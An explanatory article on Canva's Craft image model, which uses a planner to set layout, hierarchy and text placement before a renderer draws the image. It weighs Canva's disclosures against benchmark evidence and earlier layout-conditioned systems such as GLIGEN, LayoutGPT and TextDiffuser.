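# How Canva Craft plans a composition before rendering an image

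## How image generators work and where a plan fits in

Canva Craft is a text-to-image model that makes a picture from a user's written description, called a prompt. Canva, the Australian company behind the online design tool, released it on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026) reports that a planner first settles the visual relationships and the placement of text, and a renderer then makes the picture. The planner gives the renderer a composition plan, which is an explicit description of the image's elements, their positions and sizes, their order of prominence and the text to appear. Most image generators produce pictures with layouts without a separate planning stage.

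### From noise to image

The most common kind of generator is the diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Training starts with a real picture and its caption. The training program mixes random noise into the picture in a chosen proportion:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1 (the clean image) down to 0 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy image, the value of *a* and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program compares that estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. Over a very large number of training steps, the network learns to separate image from noise at every value of *a*.

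To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network, often for a few dozen rounds. Broad shapes and the positions of large objects settle early, while noise still hides finer details. Edges, textures and small lettering appear last. A diffusion model therefore arrives at a layout without producing a separate description of it that a person or a program could check. The network was once usually a U-Net, a convolutional design used in SDXL, for example. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from U-Nets to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

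The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns the words into a list of vectors. At every round, each patch of the emerging image draws on those vectors through attention, a weighted lookup whose weights depend on what the network has learned. Many systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and the program pushes the result along the difference:

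estimate = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

At w = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect, and higher values bring a closer match at some cost in variety.

Conditioning means giving a model extra information that steers its output, and captions limit how well it can work. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* that content a caption omits never reaches the model as conditioning, even when it is visible in the image. For example, few captions state that a logo fills a tenth of the image's width, and a model rarely trained on such statements has little basis for following them later.

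Autoregressive models instead produce an image one token after another, roughly as a language model produces a sentence. A tokenizer first learns to turn patches of an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes one with 196,560 possible tokens and patches 16 pixels on a side. The generator predicts each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. GoT-R1, the model that Gonuguntla (2026) examines in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, uses 576 tokens for an image 384 pixels square. The sequence commonly runs from the top left, in which case the model finishes the top of a poster before it generates the bottom.

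### What counts as single-pass

A single-pass model generates an image from a prompt without making an explicit plan first. The name is a little misleading, since a diffusion model may run its network fifty times for one image. Each run refines the same image, and none produces a plan. The number of steps doesn't determine whether a generator uses a plan. *UltraText Bench* (2026) lists several research methods for generating an image in a single step, and such a generator could work with or without a plan.

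The number of networks does not determine whether a generator is single-pass either. GoT-R1 is one network, but it writes a list of objects with coordinates before the first image token, so it is not single-pass.

Commercial products are harder to classify. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) links stray text in images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, ByteDance's Seedream-4.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2 to automatic prompt enhancement, in which software rewrites the user's request before the model draws it. A rewritten prompt is a composition plan only if it specifies the elements and where they go, and outsiders cannot see whether it does. Comparing Craft with one of these products is therefore not a clean test of planning against no planning.

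### The parts of a simple advertisement

A client might want an advertisement for an electric kettle with the kettle at the lower right, the headline "Boils in a minute" across the top, and a button labeled "Order today" at the lower left. The button is the call to action, the part that prompts the viewer to act.

Composition is the arrangement of these elements within the frame, including the empty space. Relative scale is how large the elements are compared with one another. A button as big as the kettle would spoil the picture even if both were drawn well. Visual hierarchy is the order in which viewers notice the elements, which depends on size, contrast and position. Here they should notice the kettle first, then the headline, then the button. Text placement covers where the text sits and what is behind it. White letters over white steam are unreadable even if they are spelled correctly.

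A designer could pin the layout down with bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where each element belongs by giving their corner coordinates. On a canvas that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, starting at the top left, the plan might look like this (the numbers are made up for the kettle and are not Craft's format):

| Element | Text | Top-left corner | Bottom-right corner | Share of canvas | Prominence |
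|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | none | (520, 380) | (940, 900) | 22% | 1 |
| Headline | Boils in a minute | (60, 80) | (940, 260) | 16% | 2 |
| Button | Order today | (60, 760) | (400, 880) | 4% | 3 |

Researchers who score posters look for much the same things. A poster with no clear focal point or hierarchy and badly placed text scores 2 on the five-point scale in *PosterOmni* (2026). *GAN-based Domain Adaptation for Image-aware Layout Generation in Advertising Poster Design* (2026) measures how much text and graphics cover the product, on the principle that the product should stay visible and prominent.

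### What still goes wrong

Image generators get lettering wrong partly because many text encoders split words into chunks, which makes the spelling inside a chunk hard to recover. The best models can now render short inscriptions, but others still make mistakes. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) includes a prompt for a stone monument with a name, dates and a quotation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image got everything right. Hunyuan 3.0 produced unreadable glyphs, Ideogram 3.0 replaced the dates with an unrelated number, and FLUX.2 made a placement error, engraving the correct name and dates on the pedestal instead of the floor.

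Longer text is harder to render. *UltraText Bench* requires four to twelve separate pieces of text in one image, and the English score of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 drops from 86.50 at the lightest load to 42.86 at the heaviest. Models also add unrequested words, which is a fault in an advertisement even when the requested text is correct. In tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 rendered 85% of the requested characters, but only 52% of the characters in its images had been requested. For Seedream-4.5, the figures were 91% and 75%.

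Miscounting gets worse quickly as the numbers rise. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, scored models from 0 to 1 on how close they came to the requested number of objects. The open model FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.560 for requests of 1 to 25 objects of one kind and 0.081 for 76 to 100, though human counters agreed poorly with one another in that top range. (The OpenAI images in the study date from early 2025 and say little about the company's current models.)

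Crowding may be part of the explanation. If a model places n objects at random in an image with M spots, some land on the same spot and merge, and the expected loss is about n(n − 1)/2M. With 100 spots, 12 objects lose about 0.7 and 24 lose about 2.8, so doubling the number requested roughly quadruples the loss. No objects are lost this way if each goes to a free spot. Prompts that asked for a grid scored higher on average (0.45) than those that asked for a natural scene (0.31) or a random scatter (0.32). Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim that collisions are the only cause, but the result gives some reason to think that choosing positions in advance could help.

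Attributes can also end up on the wrong object. Attention links words to regions only loosely, and nothing restricts "red" to one shirt. Liang and colleagues asked for five mariachi musicians with five different instruments, and both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-4.5 mixed up or dropped some of the instruments. The hardest requests make an attribute depend on the layout. One type of prompt in *LogicVal* (2026) requires every object in a given relation to another object to have a certain property. GPT-Image-2 scored 0.0 on these prompts and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 0.2, although Gemini handled most single-object requests and plain counts perfectly.

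The kettle advertisement is not one of these hard cases. On prompts that specify spatial relations or attributes that must not be mixed up, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 passed about 97% of the yes-or-no checks that Liang and colleagues ran. If an advertisement had ten such requirements and each failed independently 3% of the time, about one image in four would contain at least one mistake. High scores on older tests deserve less weight. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) does not use GenEval and DPG-Bench, two long-standing benchmarks, as primary evidence, because their scores are close to saturation and their rankings can differ from people's preferences.

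Whether a layout looks good is harder to check than whether its elements are in the right place. *PosterIQ* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four generators rendered text well but generally failed at advanced layouts that rely on white space or deliberate misalignment. It concluded that posters need a pipeline with a separate composing stage, but did not test one. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models it used.

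The last common complaint is about edits. A user who likes the kettle but wants a different headline changes the prompt and generates the image again. Every patch of the image depends on the whole prompt, so the new kettle may have a different handle. Benchmarks that score one image per prompt cannot measure this.

### From raw prompt to layered design

Designers of these systems can choose how much of the picture to decide before rendering starts. At one extreme, the user's prompt goes unchanged to the text encoder, and the image model determines every detail the prompt leaves out.

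A modest improvement is to have a language model rewrite the prompt in more detail. When *GenOlympiad* (2026) compared two rewriters that fed prompts to GPT-Image-2.5, the gain was significant for text fidelity but very limited for spatial reasoning. For the kettle advertisement, a rewritten prompt can describe gleaming steel and morning light without specifying where the button goes. Rewriting can also make results worse. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, Ernie-Image-Turbo scored 0.65 for character accuracy with its prompt enhancer on and 0.75 with it off.

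A plan in words gives the rough position of each element, such as a kettle at the lower right, a headline above and a button opposite. *Planning Generated Images In Stages* describes a Meta model that works this way, in a cycle of planning, sketching, inspecting and refining. In one correction, the model moves a spoon from in front of a bear to underneath it.

A plan with coordinates is much less ambiguous than one in words. GoT-R1 writes each object's name followed by a bounding box on a grid from 0 to 1,000, much like the kettle table. Chen and colleagues use a fuller format, a structured text file that describes the overall scene, gives a box for each element, and lists the relations between elements. A program can check such a plan before the image is rendered. For the kettle, it would only have to confirm that the boxes do not overlap and that the headline is spelled correctly. EconoTimes's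 description of Craft is consistent with either kind of plan.

The fully layered design, at the far end of the range, keeps its elements separate in the finished product. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* can place a generated picture inside a web page whose text, shapes and layout remain editable code. Canva sells something similar alongside Craft. The Letter Two (2026) reports that Canva AI, which runs on a design model from October 2025, can rewrite a headline without moving anything else. Live text set in a font cannot come out garbled the way painted letters can, but it is hard to make it look carved into stone or half hidden by steam. A client who wants those effects still needs a model that paints the words into the picture.

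## What Canva has disclosed about Craft

Nearly everything known about Craft comes from Canva, through the news reports that followed its launch. According to one of the fuller reports, the Korean article *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다* (송, 2026), Canva's official account introduced Craft on 22 October as the first frontier model made specifically for design. The industry uses "frontier" for the most capable current models. Canva knows how it built Craft, so its description of the two stages deserves a good deal of trust, but its claim that the design works better deserves less because it is selling the product. The news reports draw on the same announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

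### The planner's decisions

Canva says the planner interprets the prompt and decides which elements to include, their relative positions and sizes, the visual hierarchy and where the text goes. The plan for the kettle advertisement covers the same decisions.

Canva's list does not show whether Craft's plans have coordinates. "Spatial relationships" could mean a few statements such as "headline above kettle" and "button left of kettle". Both would be true whether the headline filled the top quarter of the canvas or a thin strip at the edge, so such a plan would leave much of the layout to the renderer. One report mentions bounding boxes and JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, but Canva's own description, as relayed in the launch coverage, mentions only relationships, sizes and placement.

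The planner decides where text goes, according to the coverage, but it is also unclear which part of the system writes that text. If a user asks only for "an advertisement for an electric kettle", some component has to write a headline such as "Boils in a minute" and pass the exact spelling to the renderer. The planner is the most likely candidate, since it can hardly size the headline's box without the letter count.

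송 links the two-stage design to the demands of advertisements and other working designs. Canva says the approach is meant to improve typography, control over the result, and how well the model follows instructions. The launch coverage includes no measurement of how much the planner contributes to any of these.

### Output limits and access

Craft makes images at up to 2K resolution in more than 30 aspect ratios, and Canva says it can write text in 55 languages. *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports the same resolution and about the same number of ratios. A single-pass model could offer all of these features without a planner.

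The language count is the least informative of the three figures. It doesn't show how accurate Craft is in each language or how much text it can handle. *UltraText Bench* found that models that render a few short pieces of text well can do badly with a dozen. Craft might therefore be able to render a full menu in each of the 55 languages, or only a short headline.

Craft is available in Dream Lab, Canva's image generator, and through a public API, which lets other software send it requests. EconoTimes reports that Canva also plans an MCP server, which would connect Craft to AI assistants, and is developing two faster versions of Craft.

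Anyone with API access can do some outside testing, such as sending Craft a thousand prompts and counting the misplaced objects. Measuring plan fidelity is harder because it requires the plan as well as the image. If a prompt asks for a kettle on the right and it appears on the left, a tester can't tell from the image alone whether the planner put it there or the renderer failed to follow a correct plan.

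### Whether users can edit the plan

According to EconoTimes, Canva says Craft's architecture allows more targeted changes to individual elements while keeping the rest of the composition intact, and that more advanced editing features are coming. One commentator has said that users can edit the plan itself, but Canva does not say this in its reported statements.

The launch coverage doesn't describe a screen in Dream Lab where users can edit the plan directly by dragging boxes around, or an API field that accepts a plan. It does describe Magic Layers, Canva's tool for converting a flat image into separate, editable design elements, but that tool works on the finished image and doesn't change the plan. Users could still change the plan indirectly, without seeing it. For example, if a user types "make the button bigger", the planner could change one line of a hidden plan and the renderer could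 draw the image again.

Direct editing of the plan may be among the features Canva has promised. There is no good evidence that Craft had it at launch.

### Learning from templates

Canva says it trained Craft on millions of human-made templates from its own content library. A template is a ready-made design that users adapt with their own words and pictures. The collection includes posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts, many of which contain a lot of text.

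A template can teach things that a photograph can't. 송 relays an explanation from Open Magazine, which is that templates capture typography, spacing, alignment and the way images fit with everything else. How a model might learn from them is a matter of inference, but the file format suggests an answer. A Canva template is an editable document. It stores the headline as text with a position, a size and a font, and it stores the kettle as a separate object with a position of its own. Software can read those values directly and then export the same document as an ordinary picture:

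template file → elements, boxes and wording (a composition plan)

template file → exported image (the picture that matches the plan)

Each template contains a plan and the matching picture, so it can be used to train a renderer. Training a planner requires prompts paired with plans, and because the templates don't include prompts, a person or another model has to write one that might have led to each plan.

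Object-detection software could draw a box around a kettle in a photograph of a kitchen counter, with some error, but the photograph contains no headline to learn from and may not have room for one. A flat image of a finished poster is more useful, though the software would still have to guess the font size and whether two lines of lettering belong to one text box. The template file records both, along with exact sizes, so a model would not depend on captions for that information. Chen and colleagues identified this dependence as a weakness.

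Editable files also make controlled variations easy to produce. A program can move the button from left to right and export the design again, producing two pictures that differ only in the button's position. Training on many such pairs gives a renderer direct evidence of how a change in one box should affect the image.

All of these advantages depend on Canva having trained Craft on the template files themselves. If it flattened the templates into pictures and added captions, the training data contained many good layouts but no exact plans. The launch coverage doesn't establish which Canva did. But Storyboard18's *Canva rolls out new AI features, including editable design generation* (2025) describes an earlier model that learned from Canva's design library and produces editable layers and objects. A model would have trouble learning to produce layers from flattened pictures alone, so Canva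 had probably worked out how to train on the files' structure a year before it released Craft.

Templates have weaknesses as training material too. Most of their lettering is in clean, ordinary fonts, so they provide few examples of words carved into stone or hidden behind steam. They also follow the conventions of one company's library, so a model trained on millions of them may produce tidy, familiar layouts even when a client wants something odd.

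### The claim about photographs

Some coverage reported that Craft was not trained on photographs at all. gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026) says so in its headline and contrasts Craft with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. EconoTimes likewise reports that the training examples came from designed materials rather than photographs. 송 attributes a narrower statement to Canva, that the training material was not mainly photographs.

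The narrower version is more likely to be right. A headline writer could easily shorten "not mainly photographs" to "not photographs", but a reporter seems less likely to have turned a flat denial into a partial one.

The broad claim is also hard to reconcile with the templates, because many designs contain photographs. A template for a kettle advertisement, for example, may well include a photograph of a kettle. Craft would have learned from those pictures even if Canva had never added standalone photographs to the training data.

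Craft's reported strengths also suggest that it was trained on many photographs. Although gen-ai.news presents it as a generator for graphic design more than for photorealism, Canva says that it ranked first for both portraits and landscapes on DesignArena, a site where people vote on AI-made images. JJ Fiasson, Canva's head of generative AI, has also praised its pictures of people and scenery. A model could hardly draw convincing faces without having been trained on many photographs of them. It is unknown whether the photographs inside the templates were enough or Canva added a separate collection.

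gen-ai.news suggests that training on templates avoids some of the copyright concerns about models trained on photographs. That may be true if Canva holds the necessary rights, which depends largely on what the people who made the templates, and any photographs in them, agreed to.

Plagiarism Today's *Canva Launches New Suite of AI-Powered Design Tools* covers an earlier set of products. Canva said it had not trained them on user data or on the templates, photos and graphics that people contribute to its Creators program for other customers to use. However, it was expanding the program to include training on creators' work. Creators' templates may therefore be among the millions that Craft learned from, but the coverage of Craft's launch does not identify whose templates Canva used.

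### Fine-tuning and designers' feedback

Canva also used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and says it used feedback from professional designers to develop the model. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as prompts paired with designs that experts consider good. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring results more likely.

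Designers can contribute to either method. They can pick the examples for fine-tuning, or they can judge what the model produces. Since nobody can hire enough designers to score millions of attempts, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgments. People see two images, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each image a score *r*, and the training program adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

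probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Once the predictions match people's choices well enough, the score can be used in place of a designer's judgment during reinforcement learning.

Canva has not said whether it trained Craft this way. It had designers and researchers compare more than 25,000 pairs of images from Craft and leading rival models, but it describes that work as evaluation and has not confirmed any use of the results in training.

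Using two models makes designers' feedback harder to use in training. A designer might reject a poster because the headline sits on white steam, which is a fault in the plan, or because a correctly placed headline is misspelled, which is more likely a fault in the renderer. A single score for the finished poster doesn't distinguish these cases. Canva could have asked designers to judge plans separately, or used reinforcement learning on only one of the models.

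A single-pass model without a planner could also learn from exported templates and the same designers' feedback, and it would probably make better posters as a result. If Craft outperforms a rival, the reason may therefore be its planner, its training data or the designers' feedback.

### Craft among Canva's models

*Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) calls Craft the company's first publicly available image generation model, which is true only of models Canva developed itself. Canva bought Leonardo.ai, an image generator company, in 2024. Later that year it launched Dream Lab, which used Leonardo's Phoenix technology, as TechRadar's *Canva unveils new image generator* (2024) reported. Dream Lab could make photorealistic portraits and pictures with several subjects, and it accepted other images as references. Canva also offered Lucid Origin, another text-to-image model from Leonardo.

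Canva designed and trained Craft from scratch. Leonardo's researchers took part, so some of their expertise carried over. Canva says having its own model gives it more control over quality, speed and cost.

Unlike Craft, which produces a picture, the Canva Design Model of October 2025 produces a document whose layers and objects the user can change. The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* (2025) reports that Canva built it to understand designs "on a layered and structured level", not to be a general-purpose model. Gilbane's *Canva introduces Canva AI 2.0* (2026) describes the assistant that followed in April 2026, which also builds its designs from individual, editable objects.

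| Model | Origin | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Leonardo.ai; used in Dream Lab from 2024 | An image |
| Lucid Origin | Leonardo.ai | An image |
| Canva Design Model | Canva, October 2025 | An editable, layered design |
| Craft | Canva, with Leonardo researchers, October 2026 | An image, which Magic Layers can convert into editable elements |

An editable design contains much the same information as a composition plan, so by late 2025 Canva already had a model that could produce most of such a plan. Reusing part of that model in Craft would have made sense, but there is no public confirmation that Canva did.

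### Undisclosed details

The largest gaps in the public record concern the connection between the two models:

- The format of the plan is unconfirmed. Canva has not published a sample, so the mention of JSON and bounding boxes remains a single report.
- Canva has not explained how the plan reaches the renderer. It could arrive as text, as a map of the boxes, or as vectors that no person can read. A plan in vectors would be much harder for users to inspect or correct.
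- Nor is it clear whether the renderer also sees the user's prompt. The reported list of planning decisions leaves out color, materials and lighting. If a user asks for brushed steel in morning light, those words must reach the renderer either inside the plan or in the original prompt.

Whether the renderer receives the prompt would matter most when the plan contains a mistake. Suppose the prompt asks for three kettles and the plan contains two. A renderer that receives only the plan has no information about the third. One that receives both has conflicting instructions, and it might add the third kettle, correcting the mistake but crowding a layout made for two.

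Canva also has not published the sizes of Craft's planner and renderer. It called its Design Model medium-sized and indicated that it was well below the scale of the largest language models, but gave no parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a network) or benchmark results. Without Craft's sizes, outsiders cannot compare it with a single-pass model of similar scale, which matters because a larger network might do better with or without a plan.

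The type of renderer is also unknown. Canva mentions distillation in connection with the faster versions. Developers often use distillation to reduce the number of steps in a diffusion model, but they also use it to shrink other kinds of networks, so this is only weak evidence that the renderer is a diffusion model.

No public test compares Craft with a version that lacks the planner, which would be the most direct evidence of what planning contributes. If Canva only switched the planner off, a renderer trained to work from plans would probably do badly with a raw prompt, making planning look more valuable than it is. A fairer test would train a second renderer on the same images with prompts alone, give it the same designers' feedback and a similar amount of computing power, and compare the two.

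## Why separate planning from rendering, and how a plan steers the image

In principle, a single-pass model could do everything that a planner and a renderer do together. A rule of probability shows why:

p(image | prompt) = Σ over plans p(plan | prompt) × p(image | plan, prompt)

The left side is the probability of getting a particular image from a particular prompt. On the right, p(plan | prompt) is the probability that the planner produces a given plan for that prompt. The last factor is the probability that the renderer produces the image once the plan is fixed. The sum runs over every possible plan.

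Suppose the prompt asks for a café poster with a headline, a cup of coffee, a price and a logo. The planner puts the cup in the center 60% of the time and on the right 40% of the time. The renderer paints a blue rim on half of the centered cups and a quarter of the others, so 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40% of the posters have a blue-rimmed cup. A working system picks one plan and makes one image to match, without ever calculating this sum. Over many runs, the images come out in these proportions.

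A single-pass model could learn to produce the same posters just as often, and no one could tell from the images that it had no planner. In *LLM-grounded Diffusion*, Lian, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest training a single-pass model to reproduce the results of their two-stage system, so that it could run without the language model that does the planning. The argument for planning first is therefore practical. It depends on how easily models learn, what data they can learn from, and whether anyone can check the layout before the image exists.

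### A café poster as a composition plan

The plan below is an illustration, not Craft's format. It uses JSON and a 1,000-by-1,000-unit grid with the origin at the top left. Each box lists its left, top, right and bottom edges.

```json
{
  "background": "cream wall, morning light",
  "elements": [
    {"name": "headline", "text": "Slow mornings",
     "box": [80, 70, 920, 270], "rank": 2},
    {"name": "cup", "look": "white cup of coffee",
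     "box": [250, 320, 750, 820], "rank": 1},
    {"name": "price", "text": "Flat white $4",
     "box": [80, 860, 440, 940], "rank": 3},
    {"name": "logo", "look": "small green leaf",
     "box": [820, 840, 920, 940], "rank": 4}
  ]
}
```

Each box gives both the position and the size of an element. The cup's box is centered at (500, 570), a little below the middle of the poster, and covers 25% of the canvas, while the logo's box covers 1%.

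The rank field gives the visual hierarchy explicitly, with the cup first and the logo last, and the box sizes imply it. The headline and the price both have 13 characters, counting spaces, but the headline's box is 840 units wide and the price's is 360. If each fills its box on a single line, the headline's letters are about 2.3 times as wide. A planner could make the ranks and box sizes inconsistent by mistake, for example by ranking the price first but giving it a tiny box.

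The plan keeps the wording in a separate field from the descriptions, so that the renderer paints the words "Slow mornings" but not the words "white cup of coffee".

The plan's format also affects how well a planner works. In *LayoutGPT*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had language models write layouts in the style of CSS, the code that positions items on a web page. On their 256-pixel scale, the cup would be `cup {left: 64px; top: 82px; width: 128px; height: 128px}`. They then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 put the objects in the right relation in 55% of layouts when the examples in its instructions were bare lists of numbers, and in 81% when the same examples were in CSS. They say CSS helped because these models had seen a great deal of code in training and because it gives every number a name.

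### Why two models might learn more easily than one

Suppose the cup is on the left in half of a training set's café posters and on the right in the other half, and the captions don't mention the side. Under heavy noise, the image gives almost no sign of where the cup is. Training penalizes squared error, so the network's best estimate is an average of the two layouts, with a faint cup on each side. As the noise clears, the cup settles on one side, and the headline, the price and the cup's shadow all have to fit that position.

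A renderer that receives the cup's box doesn't face this problem. For the best possible network of each kind,

error without the plan = error with the plan + error from not knowing the plan

and the last term is never negative. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GLIGEN*, make the same point informally. They argue that a network learns to use the boxes because knowing where the objects are makes the noise easier to predict.

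A smaller error in the renderer does not guarantee a better poster, since the planner still has to choose a side. Splitting the work helps only if that choice is easier to make in the plan than in the pixels. This seems plausible because the café plan has 16 coordinates, while a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel image has about 12.6 million color values.

When the training examples include plans, the objective also splits in two:

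log p(plan, image | prompt) = log p(plan | prompt) + log p(image | plan, prompt)

A developer can improve the first term with prompts and plans alone. The second term needs pictures paired with plans, but these can come from a different collection. Lettering can have its own training data too. In *UTDesign*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) rendered 6,857 characters in each of 4,194 fonts to make about 28.8 million examples for a model that draws text. They used 115,500 real designs to teach the model how text fits into a layout.

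Lian and colleagues went further than using separate data and did no new training. They gave GPT-3.5 written instructions and seven worked examples, and 99% of its layouts satisfied the prompt. GPT-4 reached 100% with a single example. Those prompts mostly tested counts, colors and relative positions, which are easier to get right than good design. *LLMs as Layout Designers* (2025) found that even strong language models had trouble with hierarchy and with aligning several objects, both of which matter a good deal on a poster.

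The plan also makes mistakes easier to trace than with a single-pass model, which leaves only the image to examine. In one failure that Lian and colleagues describe, the prompt asked for apples on a table, but the apples in the image were not on it. The layout suited a close-up from above, but the image model had drawn the table from the side. When they asked the language model for a side view with suitable object sizes, it revised the boxes, and the next image was correct.

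### What a plan leaves out

The apples went wrong because the layout had no field for the viewpoint. Every format leaves out some details. In the café plan, the cup's box does not show which side the handle is on or how the glaze catches the light. The headline's lower edge is 50 units above the cup's box, so any steam rising from the cup would soon reach it, and the boxes do not specify whether the steam passes in front of the letters or behind them.

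If the renderer receives only the plan, the last factor in the formula becomes p(image | plan), and any two prompts that produce the same plan also produce the same range of images. A renderer that also receives the prompt can recover some of what the plan left out.

Even then, the plan can make the model ignore parts of the prompt. *ReGround* (2024) studied this problem in GLIGEN and called it "description omission". Objects appear in their boxes, but details mentioned only in the prompt go missing. A related problem appeared in GLIGEN's own tests, where a version trained on boxes with blank captions made good images from boxes alone but worse ones when it also received real captions. Its FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, rose from 5.61 to 8.2.

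Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Aesthetic Image Generation via Composition Transfer*, object to boxes for another reason. They think composition is largely independent of which objects are in the picture. Their system takes the composition from a reference image, as a blurred map of the eye-catching areas and a map of the main colors. A café poster and a perfume advertisement could share both maps. They also consider it very hard to train a model to write a beautiful composition from text alone, so they have a model search a collection of images for a suitable reference.

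The designer of such a system can fill any particular gap in a plan by adding a field, such as one for the light source, the viewpoint, or which objects are in front of others. But each new field is one more thing the planner can get wrong, and any plan short of the finished image will still omit something. A good format lets the renderer decide whatever it already handles well. In *Glyph-ByT5* (2024), a diffusion model received a text box and a paragraph and set the line breaks and spacing itself, so a plan for that model doesn't need to place each line.

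### The plan as text in the prompt

The simplest way to condition a renderer on a plan is to add the plan to the prompt. The text encoder processes the plan along with the user's words, so the network needs no new parts.

A renderer trained only on ordinary captions has not learned to connect "[250, 320, 750, 820]" with a region of the canvas, so a developer has to continue training it on many images whose captions contain coordinates. ReCo, an early system of this kind, added special position tokens to the text and retrained the image model to follow them.

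Feng and colleagues tried ReCo with their language-model layouts, on prompts that gave several objects different colors. ReCo got the colors right 37% of the time, compared with 19% for GLIGEN using the same layouts. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the open diffusion model on which such systems were built, scored 13% from the prompt alone. All three figures are poor by current standards, but the gap between ReCo and GLIGEN shows how much the renderer can matter when the layouts stay the same.

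Text can carry almost anything a planner might write, including the rank field, the light and the mood. But it isn't a precise way to give positions, because the renderer has to learn from examples that 250 and 260 are next to each other. A long plan may also leave too little room in the encoder for the rest of the prompt.

### Box tokens and added attention layers

GLIGEN gives the boxes their own path into the network. For the cup, the text encoder turns "white cup of coffee" into a vector. A fixed formula turns the box's corners, rescaled to (0.25, 0.32, 0.75, 0.82), into a second vector made of sines and cosines at several frequencies, so that nearby positions get similar values. A small network merges the two vectors into one box token, which represents what the element is and where it belongs. The café poster produces four of these tokens.

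Stable Diffusion and its relatives process the image through pairs of attention layers. In the first of each pair, patches of the image draw on one another, and in the second they draw on the prompt. Li and colleagues froze both and inserted a new layer between them, in which the patches also draw on the box tokens:

patches = patches + β × tanh(γ) × attention(patches and box tokens)

The number γ starts at zero, so at first the model draws exactly as it did before the new layer was added. Training then adjusts γ and the other new values, and the boxes gradually begin to influence the image. Because the original weights never change, the model keeps what it learned in its much larger first round of training.

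β works as a switch when the model makes an image. Because broad positions settle early, Li and colleagues could set β to 1 for the first fifth of the steps and to 0 for the rest, which improved the finish and still left the objects in place.

GLIGEN measured plan fidelity by running an object detector on its generated images and comparing the detected boxes with the requested ones. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, GLIGEN scored 22.4 out of 100 for average precision, and LAMA, an earlier layout-to-image model, scored 13.4. GLIGEN could also place kinds of objects that had no boxes in its training data. On LVIS, a test with 1,203 categories, a version trained only on COCO scored 6.4, while LAMA scored 2.0 despite having trained on LVIS. More training data raised GLIGEN's score to 11.1. Real photographs scored only 25.2, so much of the gap between GLIGEN's score and 100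 was due to the detector.

GLIGEN still needed someone to supply the boxes, and LayoutGPT automated that job. Feng and colleagues tested the combination on prompts such as "a dog to the right of a bench" and on prompts that asked for specific numbers of objects:

| Source of the layout | Correct layouts, positions | Correct images, positions | Correct images, counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | – | 17.8% | 42.4% |
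| GPT-4, through LayoutGPT | 91.7% | 60.6% | 55.6% |
| People | 91.2% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| The original photographs | 100% | 62.5% | 53.2% |

The layouts in the last row were correct by definition, yet more than a third of the images still failed the position test. By 2023, then, language models could plan simple scenes about as accurately as people, and most of the remaining errors came from the renderer or the detector that judged the images.

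The jump from 17.8% to 60.6% between the first two rows overstates the value of planning, because GLIGEN had extra training on images with boxes as well as a plan, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had neither.

### A drawn mask

A plan can also reach the renderer as a picture, such as a mask. A mask is a map with the same proportions as the image, in which each spot has a label such as "cup", "headline" or "background". Unlike a pair of overlapping boxes, a mask with one label per spot shows which element is on top.

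Masks are especially useful for lettering. *TextDiffuser* (2023) labels each spot with the letter that belongs there, in a process that *Refining Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also sets out in detail. For the café poster it would go like this:

1. A transformer reads the prompt and outputs a box for each word that should appear in the image.
2. Ordinary software draws "Slow" and "mornings" into their boxes in a standard font, which produces the mask.
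3. The diffusion model receives the mask along with the prompt and removes noise as usual.
4. During training, another network tries to read the letters back from the partly cleaned image, and the program adds a penalty wherever they differ from the mask.

The second step removes much of the spelling problem. The software copies the letters exactly, so the renderer only has to follow their shapes instead of recovering the spelling from a text encoder's chunks. However, this approach takes a lot of labeled data. For *TextDiffuser*, Chen, Huang and colleagues assembled 10 million images with captions and labels for the position and shape of every character. *TextPixs* (2025) points out that the approach also requires training an additional model and running a more complicated pipeline.

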